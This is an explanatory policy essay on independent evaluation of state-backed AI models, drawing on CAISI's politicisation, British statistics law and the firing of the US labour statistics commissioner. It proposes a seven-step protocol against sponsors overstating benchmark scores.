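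CAISI's methods matter less if officials decide which results it can publish. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That order sets up a secret process for benchmarking models' hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share results, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

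The pause was partial. NIST's list of updates shows that it released assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, after the reported order. American models appear in such reports as baselines, but the list shows no assessment of an American model in its own right since the government gave the centre its present role in June 2025. Publishing assessments only of rivals' models is a form of selective reporting, even when every figure is sound.

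Criticism has come from both parties. Budd, a Republican, asked in June that CAISI be free to publish again. Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI no longer reports how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions (Khanna (2026)). The December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking had a section on censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report does not. Dropping that subject would be odd if the government wanted only to embarrass China.

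The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI means super intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent head.

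### British law on official statistics

Governments have more experience protecting statisticians who publish unwelcome figures than protecting AI evaluators. Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 removed the Office for National Statistics from ministers' control and placed it under a new body, the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament. The government proposes the authority's chair, but members of Parliament question the candidate and the House of Commons votes on the appointment. The authority writes a code of practice, judges official statistics against it, and can say publicly when someone misuses a figure.

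The UK Statistics Authority has publicly challenged ministers' use of statistics. In April 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of the month, and the government announced 122,347 for the last day. About 40,000 of these were kits that had been posted out but not yet returned. Without them the total was about 82,000. In June the authority's chair, David Norgrove, wrote to Hancock that the aim seemed to be to show as many tests as possible, even if the public understood less.

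The UK Statistics Authority sent its letter a month after Hancock had claimed success, and it cannot fine anyone or force a retraction. Weeks before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, it publicly called the Leave campaign's claim about a weekly £350 million payment misleading, but the campaign kept using the figure. A public correction raises L, the loss from exposure, only for politicians whose supporters care about the correction.

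Britain also limits how early ministers see figures, because they can't press anyone to change a number they haven't seen. Officials could once see some releases up to five working days early. A 2008 order cut this to 24 hours, and in 2017 the national statistician, John Pullinger, ended early access to the Office for National Statistics' figures. Other departments can still show their ministers figures a day early. At the World Bank, Jim Yong Kim's office had China's draft rank for almost three weeks before publication.

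An independent body can still produce inaccurate figures. The Office for National Statistics suspended its main jobs survey in October 2023 because too few households were answering, with no involvement from ministers.

### The dismissal of the American labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000 in total. Revisions are routine because many employers respond late, but these were unusually large. President Trump said the numbers were rigged, offered no evidence, and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Senate had confirmed her to a four-year term by 86 votes to 8, but the law did not stop the president from ending it early.

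The accusation does not fit how the bureau works, because career staff calculate the figures by a published method and the commissioner sees them only once they are final. The next report, under an acting commissioner, was worse for the president, with 22,000 new jobs in August and June's small gain revised to a loss of 13,000. A few days later the bureau estimated that it had overcounted jobs in the year to March 2025 by 911,000.

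Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September after economists of several political views objected. The bureau's procedures protected the figures even though the law did not protect its head. The damage is harder to measure, since future commissioners now know they may be fired over a bad jobs report. Georgiou's prosecution in Greece gave statisticians a similar warning.

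An evaluator of AI models would need legal protection for its head and procedural protection for its numbers. CAISI has neither. According to Transformer, no law sets out its duties, and it has about $15 million this year, while UK AISI has nearly six times as much. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million.

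### Standards for outside testing

Current proposals for outside testing of AI are designed for models developed by private companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations that includes METR, launched a standard called AEF-1 in late 2025. It sets minimum conditions for a tester's independence, access to the model and disclosures. The standard would allow a tester to demand the same conditions of a ministry, but the forum's members work mostly with companies.

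The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit, wants audits of all leading developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems against relevant standards. Auditors would see confidential material, because they can't use public information alone to check claims about details that a company may legitimately keep secret. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

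The definition could cover a government that builds a model, but in practice it would miss the disputes in Rio, Abu Dhabi and Seoul, which concerned sponsors' claims about ability and origin rather than safety. Most state-backed models are also too far from the frontier to be a priority for auditors of the most powerful systems.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm its members' own findings "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum), which leaves developers to decide when to use them. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would require leading companies to have a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow its advice. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum contributing first.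 A common fund would break the financial link between a developer and its tester, but someone other than the developers' own association would need to run it.

### A protocol in seven steps

The protections for statisticians can be combined with the methods that critics used against Rio 3.5 and K2 Think.

Before testing, the sponsor computes a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code derived from a file (64 characters with the common SHA-256 method). Changing a single weight produces a different code, and nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The sponsor enters the hash in a public register, so anyone who later downloads the model can check that it is the one tested. The hash must cover the weights, the prompts, any helper models and the number of attempts per question. The evaluator publishes results for every registered version, so a sponsor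 can't enter many versions and reveal only the best.

The evaluator would also need a declaration of origin, in which the sponsor names every model and dataset used to build its model. The evaluator can compare the model's weights with those of its likely parents, as Nex-AGI did with Rio 3.5, but only if it can obtain the parents' weights.

The evaluator then publishes its plan before running any tests. The plan lists the tests, the number of runs, the settings, the averaging method and any formula that converts scores into marks. It needs a rule for choosing baselines rather than a fixed list, since a strong rival may appear a week before the test. A workable rule would include every parent model, the strongest open model of any size and the strongest open model of about the same size. Each baseline runs at its developer's recommended settings and gets as many attempts per question as the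 sponsor's model. The evaluator also reproduces one of the sponsor's published scores, as CAISI does. This gives the sponsor a chance to object to the set-up before anyone knows the result.

The main test uses questions the sponsor has never seen, on machines the evaluator controls. With s as the typical score, telling apart two models that differ by d takes about

n = 2 × s(1 − s) × (1.96 / d)²

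questions. At a score of 80%, a gap of five points needs about 490 questions and a gap of two points about 3,100.

The evaluator also runs the public benchmarks that the sponsor advertised, since a comparison of the two results gives an estimate of the overstatement:

excess = (model's public score − its held-out score) − (baseline's public score − its held-out score).

An evaluator can allow for a harder held-out test by subtracting a baseline model's drop in score from that of the model being evaluated. Between CAISI's public and private software tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro drops 30 points, from 74 to 44, and Opus 4.6 drops 19, from 79 to 60. DeepSeek's drop is 11 points larger, but if Opus's scores are about as uncertain as DeepSeek's, the standard error of that difference is between eight and nine points, so it could be chance. The two tests also measure somewhat different skills. An evaluator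 would want a held-out test built to match the public one, with several hundred questions.

An independent evaluator would need to be paid from a pooled fund and chosen at random from candidates that receive no money from the sponsor or its government. A different laboratory would repeat a fifth of the measurements, and the evaluator's later fees would depend on how closely the two sets of results agree. In Gujarat, a similar package for pollution auditors cut false reports by about 80%. Several governments would have to run the fund together so that no sponsor controls it.

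The evaluator publishes all the results together on a date fixed in advance, before the sponsor's launch or budget vote, along with the error margins and the model's answers to every public test question. The sponsor sees the results no more than a day earlier and cannot block their publication.

Finally, the evaluator may correct officials in public, as the UK Statistics Authority does. Each result also carries a date.

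| Step | Rio 3.5 | K2 Think | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the full set-up | Shows whether the advertised scores belong to the published file | Puts the helper model and the three attempts on record | Little effect |
| Declared and checked origin | Exposes the Nex-N2-Pro merge before release | Nothing to find | Works only once "from scratch" has a definition |
| Published plan | Adds Nex-N2-Pro as a baseline and removes the 18-point gain | Fixes rivals' settings and the averaging method | Adds the 0.25 formula to the weights already set |
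| Held-out questions | Checks scores that few outsiders can afford to test | Replaces the test with 87 leaked problems | Tests the "benchmaxing" charge on new tasks |
| Random evaluator, pooled fund | Ends the city company's testing of itself | Ends the university's testing of itself | Replaces judges the ministry's agency picks repeatedly |
| All results at once | Includes the 11 benchmarks with little gain | Shows K2 Think's score without help next to its rivals' | Releases the full marks on 18 August |
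| Public correction | Answers the mayor's story of a year's training | Answers the claim on the president's website | Little effect |

The published plan is the most useful step. It would have changed the headline in both Rio and Abu Dhabi, and it costs almost nothing. No step would have settled South Korea's main dispute, which was whether public money should go to the most capable model or the most usable one. That is a political choice, and an evaluator can only insist that the ministry make it before the scores are known.

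### Cost, secrecy and small languages

Testing has become expensive, which is an objection to the protocol, but mathematics tests still cost little. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have raised Artificial Analysis' bills and are pricing out start-ups and academic laboratories. K2 Think's mathematics comparison used 263 questions and 16 runs. At about 30,000 tokens an answer, that is some 126 million tokens per model, or about $440 at DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro output. Agent tests, in which a model works through a long task, cost more, since CAISI allows up to a million tokens per task. Renting 16 processors for a week to run a model the size of Rio 3.5 would cost about $8,000 at $3 an hour each.

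An evaluator would spend more on people than on computing. If an expert charges $200 to write and check a question, 500 new questions cost $100,000. Even if the whole evaluation cost $300,000, that would be about 1% of the 40 billion won that South Korea spends on processors for one team over six months. A city with a small budget might reasonably pay only for the origin check and one test. According to UK AISI, France's evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to start by asking which decision the result will inform.

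Secret questions make a result hard to reproduce. With PortBench, for example, readers have to trust CAISI that the test is fair. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for openness about purpose and method while withholding dangerous or easily leaked material. The evaluator can go further by publishing a hash of its question set before the test and the questions themselves afterwards. Outsiders can then confirm that nobody changed the questions once the scores were in, but the evaluator needs a new set for every round. NIST has started a programme similar to a held-out test, which grades models in selected fields on exclusive data (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

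Models for small languages are the hardest to evaluate independently. Many state-backed models exist to serve a language that foreign companies neglect, and the Artificial Analysis index tests only English. The linguists who could write good questions often work for universities that the sponsor funds. An evaluator could recruit abroad, such as in Belgium for a Dutch model or in Singapore for a Malay one, but it may find almost nobody for a language spoken in only one country. It might also manage only 200 questions, in which case two models scoring around 80% would need to differ by about eight points for the gap to be statistically significant. The evaluator would often have to report that it found no difference, which a sponsor could accept if its aim was a usable model in the language.

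### Capture and refusal

Governments can capture an evaluator by choosing its head, cutting its budget or leaving its reports unpublished. The first has happened to CAISI, and so has the third if the reports of the June order are right. Joint testing makes capture harder, because when two governments hold the same results, neither can quietly change them. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The protection is weaker when both governments want the same answer. Two allies judging a Chinese model may share a bias, so a panel for state-backed models would need members whose governments are rivals.

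A sponsor can also refuse to be evaluated, though this matters little if the model's weights are public. CAISI needed no permission from Z.ai or DeepSeek because it downloaded their models and ran them on its own servers. If a government keeps its model closed and refuses access, the evaluator can only publish a list of the sponsors that declined. Argentina ignored much stronger pressure for nine years. The list would matter most to sponsors that need foreign investors, and hardly at all to a government addressing its own voters.

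### How far full openness can replace an evaluator

Switzerland's Apertus is a good test of whether openness makes an evaluator unnecessary. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training code, saved copies from different stages of training, and the programs that assemble its training data.

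Outsiders can therefore do much of the evaluator's work. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 60 terabytes of text, which fits on a few hard disks, so a critic can search it for benchmark questions as the ETH researchers did with K2 Think's smaller dataset. An exact search would miss questions that someone has reworded or translated, and translation is a bigger problem when the data covers 1,000 languages. The model's origin is easier to check, because copies saved during training show how the weights developed from their starting values.

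Checking that the published data produced the published weights is harder. Repeating the whole training would take thousands of processors. A less demanding test is to repeat a short stretch of training between two saved copies of the model and check whether the result is close to the later copy.

Developers of a fully open model still choose which tests and baselines to report. Apertus's developers claimed leading results on multilingual tests among fully open models, a narrow category like the one MBZUAI used for K2 Think V2. The claim is reasonable, but a newspaper reader may take it to mean that Apertus rivals the best American systems. A fully open model also has no held-out score until someone outside the project writes new questions and tests the model on them.

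Someone also has to examine the model. Nex-AGI examined Rio 3.5 within a day because the city had used Nex-AGI's work without credit. Critics can examine far more of Apertus, but no company has a comparable reason to search 60 terabytes of data for leaked exam questions. Switzerland could pay a foreign laboratory to do it for a tiny fraction of the training cost. The MathArena researchers are the obvious candidates within Switzerland, but they work for one of the universities that built the model.
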